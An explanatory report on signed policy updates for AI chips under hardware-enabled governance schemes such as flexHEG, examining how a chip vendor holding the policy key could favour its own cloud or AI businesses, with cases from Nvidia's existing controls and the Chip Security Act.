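# Chipmakers that hold the policy keys to AI chips, and the risk that they favour their own businesses

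## What is a policy key on an AI chip, and who would hold it?

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind large AI models. Developers train their most capable models on many thousands of these chips at once, and a handful of companies design nearly all of them. This makes the chips a convenient place to enforce rules on AI. A government that cannot see what a developer does inside a data centre could require the chips to block training runs above a certain size, or to stop working if they are smuggled. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nobody knows which rules will still make sense in five years, so many proposals include a way to change a chip's rules after it is sold.

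A *policy key* is the secret signing key whose signature makes a chip accept a new rule about how its owner may use it. The cryptographically signed message that carries the rule is a *policy update*, as distinct from an update that only repairs a fault. The chip's *vendor*, the company that designs and sells it, is an obvious candidate to hold the key. But a vendor may also own a cloud business or an AI lab, or have a stake in one, in which case some of its customers are also its competitors. The worry is that such a vendor would use the key to favour those businesses. No public evidence shows a chipmaker doing this with a policy update, and the chips that would accept such updates are mostly still designs on paper. The concern rests on analogies with other signing keys and with other companies that controlled something their rivals needed.

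### What a signature proves

To make digital signatures, a signer generates two numbers together: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives out. The signer runs the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short number that changes completely if one character of the file changes. A second calculation combines this number with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A chip that has the public key installed at the factory can therefore check whether a message came from that signer for the rest of the chip's life, however the message reaches it.

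The check shows only that the key holder approved this exact file. It does not test whether the rule in the file is sensible or fair, so a chip with flawless cryptography will enforce an unfair rule as reliably as a fair one.

Chips already rely on signatures for their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two common protections. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection makes a device reject firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in its secure memory, so the owner cannot return to an earlier version. A policy update would use the same mechanisms for a different purpose.

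### The flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne's report is one of three published in April 2025 on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the series, and the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the concept. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), described the core idea, a layer of certified firmware on each chip that checks computations against rules from a multilateral decision-making process and receives updates through periodic broadcasts.

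The overview volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), places the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof *secure enclosure*. A small *guarantee processor* sits between the chip and the outside world and can read what goes in and out. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The circuit can also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

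One use of the guarantee processor is *attestation*, which means signing a statement about the chip's identity, software or use that others can check. A developer could use this to prove that a model took less than some amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or the code. The other use is enforcement, in which the processor holds a *ruleset*, the set of rules in force on the chip at a given time, and blocks work that breaks it. The factory would normally install the first ruleset, and signed updates would replace it later. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional, but without it a key-holder has no direct means of stopping anyone's work.

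Enforcement can also run through an *operating licence*, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip refuses some or all work. Petrie and colleagues contrast this with a ruleset. A ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, while an authority can grant or deny a licence to one particular device, for reasons the chip itself cannot observe. (They note that researchers at RAND had called a similar mechanism "offline licensing", a term that also appears in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).)

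An AI chip can be built to stop unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop, but would gain nothing by blocking a renewal because the chip would then stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how renewal works. The chip generates a number that it will use only once, the authoriser signs that number, and the chip checks the signature before it continues. An old permission won't work because its signature is for an old number. The paper also proposes putting thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would check separately for a current authorisation, so that an attacker could not get round the control by defeating just one.

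### A policy update from start to finish

Suppose the people in charge of a ruleset decide that no chip may contribute to a training run above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test at regular intervals. In the flexHEG design, the rule would reach the chips roughly as follows.

1. Engineers write the rule as program code, or change a number in an existing file of settings. Some rules do not survive this step. A chip can count operations, but it cannot tell whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system means to repair them or to exploit them.
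2. Each signer computes the hash of the finished file and signs it with a private key.
3. The signers publish the file and the signatures. Any channel will do, so a data centre without an internet connection can carry the update in by hand.
4. The guarantee processor computes the hash again and goes through the signatures. It ignores signers that are not on its list, counts nobody twice, and checks each remaining signature against the public key it has stored. Once the valid signatures reach the required number, it accepts the update.
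5. The new rule takes effect. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting computation, chips attach to the data they exchange a record of the operations that went into it, which makes it harder to disguise one large run as several small ones.
6. A clock inside the device counts down the update's lifetime, for example three months. If the owner has not installed a successor by then, the chip locks, or it falls back on a *baseline ruleset* that allows only a restricted range of work.

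Petrie and Aarne also describe another form of deadline, in which each licence names a minimum version of the rules and a chip with an older version stops even if its licence is fresh. Either way, the signer has power over the owner because updates are compulsory. The third volume, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), considers chips with no forced updates. Owners would then install only the updates that left them better off, so in practice the rules could only loosen. That would protect owners from a self-interested signer, but the signer could never tighten a rule or force a repair.

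Aarne and Petrie treat firmware updates and rule changes as a single process, and they expect early versions to need lifetimes as short as a month because of bugs. An owner who needs a bug fix may therefore have to accept a new rule with it.

In *flexHEG*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Dalrymple suggested that policies should be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that the system could respond to an AI emergency as it unfolds. That is about 13,000 times as often as every three months. Petrie and Aarne see frequent renewal mainly as a burden on operators, and propose one-way data links that let licences in but nothing out. A problem more relevant to favouritism is that, at ten-minute intervals, hardly anyone outside the signing body could examine a rule before it took effect.

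### Who signs

Petrie and colleagues leave open who signs updates, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Under the general "*k* of *n*" rule, *n* parties hold keys and an update needs signatures from *k* of them. In the simplest case, a vendor signs alone and both numbers are one. The threshold can also depend on the change, so that adjusting a setting within an agreed range takes fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

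For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie would require every one of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign each change. The approvers' public keys would be placed in the guarantee processor during assembly. Each approver could then veto rules that serve one party, but it could also refuse to sign anything and let everybody's chips expire. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. If that fraction is small, an approver could sign a strict new ruleset in public and secretly extend the old, looser one for its own data centres. One remedy they suggest is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs.

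Aarne and Petrie's main alternative is voting, and they think some large multinationals might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for themselves. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a party can block it alone only by holding more than *n* − *k* votes (they write *n* − *k*, which is one too few). The others could outvote any party without that many votes and, for instance, pass a ruleset that throttles a type of AI chip or model used mainly by one state.

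They raise this as a danger between states, but it also makes it less reassuring that a ruleset is the same for everyone. A rule can apply to every chip and still target one party, if that party does something distinctive that a chip can measure. A commercial signer could use rules in the same way.

Davidad's criteria include protections against misuse of this kind. The hardware should restrict its owner only under policies the authority has openly disclosed, with no secret way to shut someone down. A quorum of signers should be able to change the quorum, so that a scheme could begin with one or a few governments and add others later without new chips. An update should also be able to permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy, so that the signers could make promises they couldn't take back.

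The irreversible limits would be the most valuable of these for a customer who distrusts the signer, but they also look like the hardest to build. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judge them most likely infeasible on early versions. The limits would need a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that has to be right the first time, because nobody could ever change it. Even then, those with the power to set rules would have to choose to limit that power. Aarne and Petrie add that it is difficult to state precisely, in technical terms, that future rules must not disadvantage particular states. A ban on rules that favour the signer's own cloud looks no easier to write as code. The changeable quorum also carries a risk, since a procedure that can add signers can presumably remove them too.

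### Abuse by governments, and the other kind

In their flexHEG work, Aarne and Petrie worry mainly about abuse by governments, which could use their control of the system for their own interests and lose sight of its security purpose. To prevent this, they suggest that several states would have to consent to a rule change, and that enforcement would stay off people's personal communication devices. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to withhold their licences. Small clusters of chips might always remain free to run anything, but that would do little for a large cloud company in a dispute with its chip supplier, because the company's business depends on big clusters.

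This literature does discuss the vendor's commercial interests, but in other contexts. Aarne and Petrie observe that chip developers rush products to market and compromise on security testing, and that buyers are poorly placed to notice. In an essay on hardware-enabled verification, the Institute for Progress (IFP) doubts that the industry has the incentives to build such hardware unaided. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government promise chip firms better access to export markets if they build the security features. A later CNAS publication (2024) separates desirable from undesirable mechanisms. Its good example is Apple's Secure Enclave, where the company holds the keys and only legitimate firmware is admitted to iPhones and MacBooks. Its bad example comes from a government agency, the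 National Security Agency.

None of these discussions covers a chipmaker using the key against a customer because the customer competes with it. The omission is fairly natural, since the flexHEG reports focus on preventing catastrophe and keeping agreements between rival states, and a dispute between two cloud companies looks minor by comparison. Such a dispute looks more important if the chipmaker is the one that signs the policies.

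In competition policy, *self-preferencing* means using control of something that rivals depend on to treat one's own business better than theirs. Here, the business treated worse is a *downstream rival*, a customer of the vendor that competes with a business the vendor owns, part-owns or partners with. The difference in treatment must follow ownership. For example, a vendor is self-preferencing if it renews its own cloud's licences automatically but puts a competitor's through a two-week review, with no difference in risk between them, even if both get their licences in the end. A vendor that withholds a licence from a customer with unpaid bills is not self-preferencing if its own cloud would lose its licence for the same reason. A vendor that disables chips on a government's order is not self-preferencing either, although the government may well be abusing its power.

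Safeguards against misuse by a state do not work as well against a vendor that favours its own business. Requiring signatures from several rival states is a good check on any one of them, because each has reason to refuse a rule aimed at itself. The states have no such reason to search a technical update that the vendor drafted for small commercial advantages, and the vendor's home government might not object if it found one.

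### Why the vendor is the likely default

The vendor starts with most of what is needed to hold the policy key, although a regulator, a standards body or a group of states could in principle hold it from the beginning.

An early licensing scheme would almost have to rely on the manufacturer's signature, partly because firmware could be deployed much sooner than new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG hardware built into new chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ungoverned chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer begins active work. They think it may be possible to write firmware for existing chips that requires occasional authorisation "from the manufacturer or a regulator". But existing chips with Secure Boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and the designs are mostly proprietary, so outsiders would also need the manufacturer's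 help to write it. CNAS likewise names the manufacturer first, with a licence key that comes from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", and its staged plan begins with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to exported chips.

The vendor also knows which chips are genuine. To check an attestation, or to address a licence to one device, an authority needs a list of the public keys of genuine chips. Petrie and Aarne expect the chip's manufacturer to supply that list normally, as Nvidia already does for customers who check attestations offline. For international use, they would prefer several parties to monitor production and publish their own lists for comparison. This would require observers in the factory.

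The policy key could be held by someone other than the chip vendor. Several companies make parts for an AI server, and Petrie and Aarne see most promise for outsiders in the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the wider cluster. Amazon already substitutes its own in some Nvidia-based systems, but it also has a cloud business, so a key in that component could raise the same conflict of interest. IFP proposes a public programme of about $30 million over three years to develop an open design that industry could adopt. Both routes still depend on cooperation from chip designers or data centre operators at deployment.

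Even a law that gave the policy key to a regulator might leave the vendor in final control. Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can also change the list of accepted signers. If the regulator's public key sits in ordinary firmware, and the vendor's signature alone is enough to replace that firmware, the vendor can replace the regulator's key. The full flexHEG design prevents this by giving the guarantee processor its own firmware, which nobody can change without the required signatures. A quick retrofit to chips already in data centres would probably not prevent it.

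## What control do chipmakers already keep over chips they have sold?

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. It signs their firmware and confirms to third parties that the chips are genuine. Its licences restrict how customers may use the software that the chips need, and in November 2026 it announced that some customers would also have to run its monitoring software. No public evidence shows that it holds a policy key for the chips.

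### Signed firmware

Nvidia's AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), check a signature on their firmware before running it. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) describes how manufacturers set up such checks on devices in general. The public keys installed at the factory are called *trust anchors*, and the device's code determines what each one can authorise. The anchor for the first stage of start-up usually sits in fuses inside the processor, where nobody can change it without replacing the device. The same anchor or another one authorises software updates. A manufacturer that loses the matching private key may have to recall every device.

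Richardson also mentions network appliances that must validate a licence key with the vendor before they will work. An operating licence for AI chips would extend that practice to much more expensive hardware.

A signature requirement can hinder outsiders even if nobody intends it to. Volunteers working independently of Nvidia started Nouveau, a driver (the software through which a computer controls a chip) for Nvidia GPUs. Starting with a generation of graphics cards that went on sale in 2014, Nvidia required its own signature on the firmware that manages the card's clock speed. Nvidia's own driver was unaffected, but Nouveau could run those cards only at the low speed at which they start up, and its developers had to wait for Nvidia to release firmware they could use.

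AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, does much the same. Anyone can read and change its open-source Linux driver, but the driver loads firmware that AMD has signed.

Neither company's signature currently works as a policy key, mainly because updates are voluntary. An owner who dislikes a new version can stay on the old one, and the chip will keep working. Owners still have reasons to update, since new versions fix security holes and recent AI software often needs a recent driver. But a restriction hidden in an update would not reach customers who chose to wait. Today's GPUs fit Aarne and Petrie's case of chips without forced updates fairly well.

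### Vouching for a chip

A company that rents chips in someone else's data centre may not want the operator to see its data or its model. *Confidential computing* keeps the data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The technique was first used on ordinary processors, and Intel calls its extension to GPUs relatively new.

Before sending anything, the customer needs proof that the protected area is real. The GPU supplies an attestation that contains hashes of its firmware and settings. *NVIDIA Attestation* (2026), a summary of the company's documentation, lists three services that Nvidia runs for checking attestations. The Reference Integrity Manifest service publishes the values that genuine firmware should produce. The OCSP service reports whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate, its signed statement that a key is genuine. The Remote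 Attestation Service does the whole comparison for the customer.

Intel has its own service that attests Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs. This gives customers another verifier, but any verifier still depends on certificates and reference values from Nvidia. If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the chip would keep computing, and its owner would lose only the customers who require attestation. There is no known case of Nvidia doing this for commercial reasons. AMD has a similar role for its server processors because it issues their certificates.

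Google has mostly rented out its AI chips, called TPUs, instead of selling them. Its parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks their locations across all its data centres to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). A company that owns the machines can refuse or limit a customer's work without special cryptography. A policy key would therefore matter to Google mainly for chips in other companies' buildings.

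### Limits on what buyers may do

Nvidia has restricted the use of its products several times for commercial reasons. Three cases are well known, and only one involved a technical control.

In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect when it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said it wanted to leave more cards for people who play video games. On the same day it introduced a separate line of processors for miners, which brought in about $550 million in Nvidia's 2022 financial year. So the limiter also helped Nvidia sell different products to gamers and miners. It applied only to new cards, and Nvidia said it would not slow down cards it had already sold. Miners eventually recovered the lost speed. AMD said at the time that it would not block any kind of work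 on its cards.

Nvidia restricts the use of its consumer cards in data centres by contract alone. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce driver to forbid use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Buyers owned their cards, but the cards were of little use without the driver. Nvidia said it had not designed them for dense racks that run around the clock. That explanation has some merit, but the change also steered cloud companies and universities towards Nvidia's data centre cards, which cost several times as much.

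The third case concerns CUDA, the software platform on which programmers write most code for Nvidia GPUs. A translation layer lets a program compiled for CUDA run on another company's chip, and AMD funded one called ZLUDA for a time. Around 2021, Nvidia's online licence began to forbid reverse-engineering the output of its CUDA tools to translate it for non-Nvidia hardware, though the term didn't attract wide attention until March 2024. Nvidia doesn't explain the term in the licence. Programmers can still adapt their own source code for other chips, but the term makes the quickest way of switching legally risky.

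Of the three restrictions, the CUDA term comes closest to foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out or making it costlier for them to compete, but the companies it disadvantages are rival chipmakers. None of the three singled out a customer for competing with a business in which Nvidia had a stake. They do show that Nvidia is willing to limit what buyers do with hardware they own, and that it can profit from a restriction even when its stated reason is sincere.

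### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's newest form of control is Fleet Intelligence, which began as a convenience for customers. The software lets data centre operators monitor their GPUs. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that it was opt-in when Nvidia first described it in December 2025. Converge Digest (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026, free, for three generations of data centre GPUs (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin).

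The operator installs a small program, or *agent*, on each machine. Nvidia says the agent gathers information about the machine and displays it in a portal on Nvidia's cloud, where the operator can follow use across all its sites and see warnings about temperature or power. Nvidia has released the agent's code so that customers can inspect it. The agent only reads from the machine and, as Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* notes, does not change its configuration, so it cannot enforce a ruleset in its present form. The agent can also check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine, but daily.dev reports that this works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

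On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for *neoclouds* (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered over 100,000 GPUs, which is no more than some single AI clusters contain. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement does not specify a start date, which chips the requirement covers or what happens to an operator that declines.

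Buyers have little power to refuse the new compliance measures. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that resells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, called them "another hurdle" in an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). He said his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approved for GPUs.

The requirement came at the end of a month in which Nvidia and its sellers reportedly tightened several other conditions of supply:

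- Foreign cloud providers would have to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.
- Sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, as Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays from CNBC.
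- Neoclouds must hand over lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates any chips, and Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information; Nvidia declined to comment.

Export law explains much of the control chipmakers keep over chips they have sold. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to get a US licence if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A chipmaker that ignored where its products went would be taking a serious legal risk.

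The same measures give Nvidia commercially valuable information. It can learn who a neocloud's customers are and how much capacity each wants, and Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia's servers data on how heavily the neocloud uses its chips. Nvidia has invested in some neoclouds that compete with the ones it is questioning. There is no evidence that it has passed such information on, but a vendor would need this knowledge to write a rule that hurt one customer and spared another.

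### Nvidia's statement against kill switches

Nvidia has publicly opposed stronger controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned the company in the summer of 2025 and said, citing unnamed American experts, that it had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia replied in August, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

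Nvidia's argument against hardware backdoors depends on a distinction between software and hardware. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), users can switch software features such as "find my phone" and remote wiping on or off, whereas a control built into the hardware is permanent, and so are its flaws. Nvidia's historical example of such a control is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access.

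The distinction is less clear now that Nvidia requires Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud can presumably still remove the agent, but it may get no more chips if it does. The agent is still far from a kill switch, because removing it does not stop the chips the neocloud already has.

The statement is also some evidence against the worry about favouritism. Nvidia says its GPUs should not have something very close to an operating licence, so it does not appear to be seeking a policy key. But it was trying to reassure Chinese buyers at the time, and a law could require it to hold a key even if it never asked for one.

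### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to catch smuggled chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, introduced the House version in May 2025 with the Republican Bill Huizenga. Foster had wanted the law to go further, and told Reuters that month that he also planned to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper licence under export controls.

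The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is milder. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal experience, quotes the main passages. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count, as would signed or written declarations by companies and a location check that uses *pings*. Trusted servers time how long a message takes to reach the chip and return, which gives a maximum distance between the server and the chip. This method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. It also cannot show who is using the chip.

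The Commerce Department would choose among the mechanisms and, within a year of enactment, would have to require one for every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The core requirement applies to the product and leaves open who would run the mechanism. Auditors could carry out inspections with little help from the chipmaker, but the chipmaker would have to sign any firmware and would probably run the service behind it too.

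Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to impose them, so Rehman calculates that they might arrive about four years after the Act. Even then, the requirement would apply when a chip is exported or transferred. The quoted provisions deal with whether a chip is where it should be, and do not provide for changing what an owner may compute on a correctly located chip.

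The industry has disputed whether location checks can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account in an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that when the technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

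Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only source for the conversation, so his account alone is weak evidence, but it fits other public information. Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that its Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip was in, and eighteen days after the interview appeared, it required foreign neoclouds to use the software. It now looks hard to defend calling a rough location check on a cooperative customer "infeasible", though it may still be fair to call such checks "untested" against smugglers with the money and skill to make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

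The Act's chances of passing have improved quickly. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and summarises the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

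### What a policy key would add

Nvidia's existing powers apply mostly when it sells a chip or when the customer later wants something from it. It can withhold the next shipment, attach terms to a driver or decline to vouch for a chip. These powers are considerable while demand exceeds supply, and a vendor could already abuse them. The Chip Security Act would add a legal duty to verify where exported chips are, and might make the vendor responsible for the technical side of that verification.

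Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to go further with his next bill, in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip could connect only after a check that the licence was valid, so whoever issued the licence could stop a chip that its owner had already paid for.

A policy key would also let its holder change the conditions for running every chip in use, as often as it liked. No chipmaker is known to have that power over data centre GPUs today. A cloud company that falls out with Nvidia can keep running the chips it owns on the driver it already has, perhaps for years, while it looks for another supplier. If those chips needed a new signature every three months, the company would have at most three months to find a new supplier before they stopped running.

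## How could a signed update favour the signer's own business?

A policy key works only on chips that accept its signature. Nvidia could not slow down an AMD chip by signing a rule, because the AMD chip would reject Nvidia's signature. The companies most exposed to a vendor's key are therefore its own customers, especially those that compete with it in businesses that use its chips.

The vendor's own cloud uses the same chips as rival clouds, so a rule that made every chip worse would hurt it too. To favour its own cloud, the vendor has to apply different rules to its rivals or find a single rule that hurts them more.

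Rival chipmakers face a less direct risk when their products have to work with the vendor's. In the flexHEG design, a guarantee processor looks up another device's public key before sending it encrypted data, and the manufacturer would normally supply the table of keys. If the vendor left a competitor's network card out of the table, the card would be useless in clusters of the vendor's chips. The same applies to network switches that process data in transit, since Petrie and Aarne would require those to have guarantee processors too.

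A rule could also stop models from moving to competitors' chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule, meant to keep powerful models under control, that would never allow a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation to move to a device without flexHEG protections. If the vendor decided which devices qualified and listed only its own, a lab that trained such a model on the vendor's chips could not run it on anyone else's. Something similar could happen if a government made the vendor's attestation format a legal standard, because competitors would have to follow every change the vendor made to it.

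A signed update could harm the signer's downstream rivals in at least seven ways. The evidence for these comes from the flexHEG reports, which are mostly about abuse by states, and from terms that Nvidia has reportedly set for its customers.

### Rules that single out an owner

The crudest update would list particular chips and restrict only those. A chip holds no record of its owner, but it has its own identity key, which the vendor could match to a customer through its sales records. The rule could also check for hardware that only one cloud company uses, such as a particular network card. Anyone could spot a company's name in a published ruleset, but few people besides the vendor and the owner of the stopped chips would recognise a list of 100,000 device numbers.

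The vendor would not need a list if chips needed its operating licences or relied on its servers to check their location. In Petrie and colleagues' location check, a chip goes into a restricted mode unless it can show that it is near a trusted server. Whoever runs the servers decides which places are acceptable. If the chip identifies itself when it contacts a server, the operator can also shut down that chip by not answering. Chips could contact the server anonymously, but the operator might refuse to answer anonymous requests.

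A rival lab that rents its chips is harder to single out. The lab may use several clouds, and a chip cannot detect who ultimately benefits from a computation. To hurt the lab, the vendor might have to restrict a whole cloud, including customers it did not intend to target.

There are good security reasons for rules of this kind. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An update that disabled smuggled chips would need the sort of list described above. Nvidia's sellers already discriminate by customer. They refuse to supply clouds that rent to Chinese firms, which Stan links to a new US rule.

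The best way to tell the motives apart is to ask for the criterion behind the list and have someone else apply it. If the criterion is renting to Chinese firms, a cloud that does so should be on the list even if the vendor owns part of it. A cloud can prove that it received a licence by showing it, but Petrie and colleagues consider it technically harder to prove that an authority did not issue one.

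### Thresholds that catch the competition

A vendor can also favour itself with a numerical limit, which looks fairer because it applies to everyone. Suppose the vendor's largest cloud cluster has 16,000 chips and its main competitor has a cluster of 30,000. An update that required special approval for clusters above 20,000 chips would affect the competitor but not the vendor. The vendor could truthfully say that larger clusters can train more dangerous models.

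That is a reason to have a limit, but not a reason to set it at 20,000 rather than 35,000. The vendor has to pick some number, and Aarne and Petrie, discussing which chips an agreement should cover, accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect and need regular renegotiation. So an arbitrary-looking number is only weak evidence of favouritism. It would be more suspicious if the vendor had changed the number after seeing the sizes of its customers' clusters, or if its risk analysis would have justified a lower limit that also applied to its own cloud.

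When a limit is published, anyone can check whom it affects. The US licensing rule for overseas data centres with Chinese customers, for example, sets its limit at 12 million "points" of processing performance. Faisal reports that data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

Nvidia's reported demand that cloud providers sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies is harder to examine. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia passed the demand on verbally through its sales force and regional teams, and applied it only to new contracts. The demand has an obvious security purpose, but a customer who hears a number from a salesperson cannot easily find out whether its competitors heard the same one. A policy update would at least put the number in writing, but unlike Nvidia's demand,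 it could also change the terms for chips the customer had already bought.

### Exemptions for certified configurations

An update could impose a slow inspection on all large jobs but exempt certified systems, meaning servers with an approved combination of chip, network card and firmware. If the vendor sells that combination and uses it in its own cloud, the cloud is exempt from the first day. A competitor that designed its own network card has to apply for approval, as does any other network card maker.

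Exemptions can also cover software. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as running a known model with its safeguards in place, and that chips could then always run them. If authorities signed most of the popular models, most chips that serve models to users might not need an operating licence. This would protect owners from a signer who withheld licences. But if the vendor decided which models to sign, it could approve its partner's new model in launch week and delay approving a competitor's.

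To an outsider, all this would look like quality control, and often it would be. The vendor knows its own equipment best, and an unfamiliar network card might feed false data to the guarantee processor. The vendor also has a reason to approve models slowly, because their dangers may only become clear long after release, and Petrie and colleagues have in mind approvals that nobody could withdraw.

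How a vendor treats outsiders who apply for an exemption would be good evidence of its motives. A vendor with honest motives can publish a test and exempt any system that passes, about as quickly as it exempted its own. If outsiders have no way to apply, or the vendor's own system never took the test, the security explanation becomes much less convincing.

### Earlier notice and faster approval

Even when two companies receive the same update, the one that sees it first has an advantage. A cloud provider with a month's notice can adapt its software before a new rule takes effect, but a competitor that learns of the rule only on the day it takes effect may have to halt jobs while its engineers rewrite them.

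The vendor could also favour its own business when it grants approvals. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's scheme for connecting chips into a cluster, each guarantee processor asks an outside system for permission to send data to the others. If the vendor ran that system, it could answer requests from its own cloud business within an hour but take up to two weeks to answer everyone else. A competitor's new cluster would sit idle while it waited, even if it complied with every rule.

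The signed file would not reveal either practice. The vendor would also have a reasonable explanation, since engineers like to test a risky update on machines they control before sending it to everyone else. They also have reason to keep a security fix quiet until it is ready.

A vendor could help show whether its own cloud gets updates early for testing by disclosing who received each draft and when, and how long it took to approve requests of similar risk. A genuine test site also has to install restrictive updates early. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could delay a restrictive update until everyone else had installed it, and then be the only one still able to do what the new rule forbids. If a vendor's cloud always got looser rules first and stricter ones last, testing would not explain the pattern.

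### Checks that slow some workloads more than others

It takes computing power to check or protect a computation, and some workloads need more of it than others. Petrie and Aarne give order-of-magnitude estimates for encryption on Nvidia's H100 chip:

- about 0.5% of the chip's computing power to encrypt everything sent over PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network
- about 3% for everything sent over NVLink, a faster link between GPUs
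- about 11% for everything that moves between the chip and its memory.

These figures assume that each connection runs at full speed. If a rule required encryption on NVLink, the slowdown would therefore be small for jobs that seldom use the link and larger for jobs that use it heavily.

Other checks could rule out some AI models. Petrie and Aarne consider making developers declare every step of a computation before it starts. This works for a *dense* model, which goes through the same steps whatever the input. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each piece of its input through only a few of its parts, and which parts it uses is determined only as it runs, so a standard declaration cannot describe the steps in advance. A vendor whose partner used dense models could insist on advance declarations and correctly say that they make checking easier.

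Automated checks will sometimes flag innocent work, presumably more often when it is unusual. The developer may then have to choose between stopping the job and revealing how it works.

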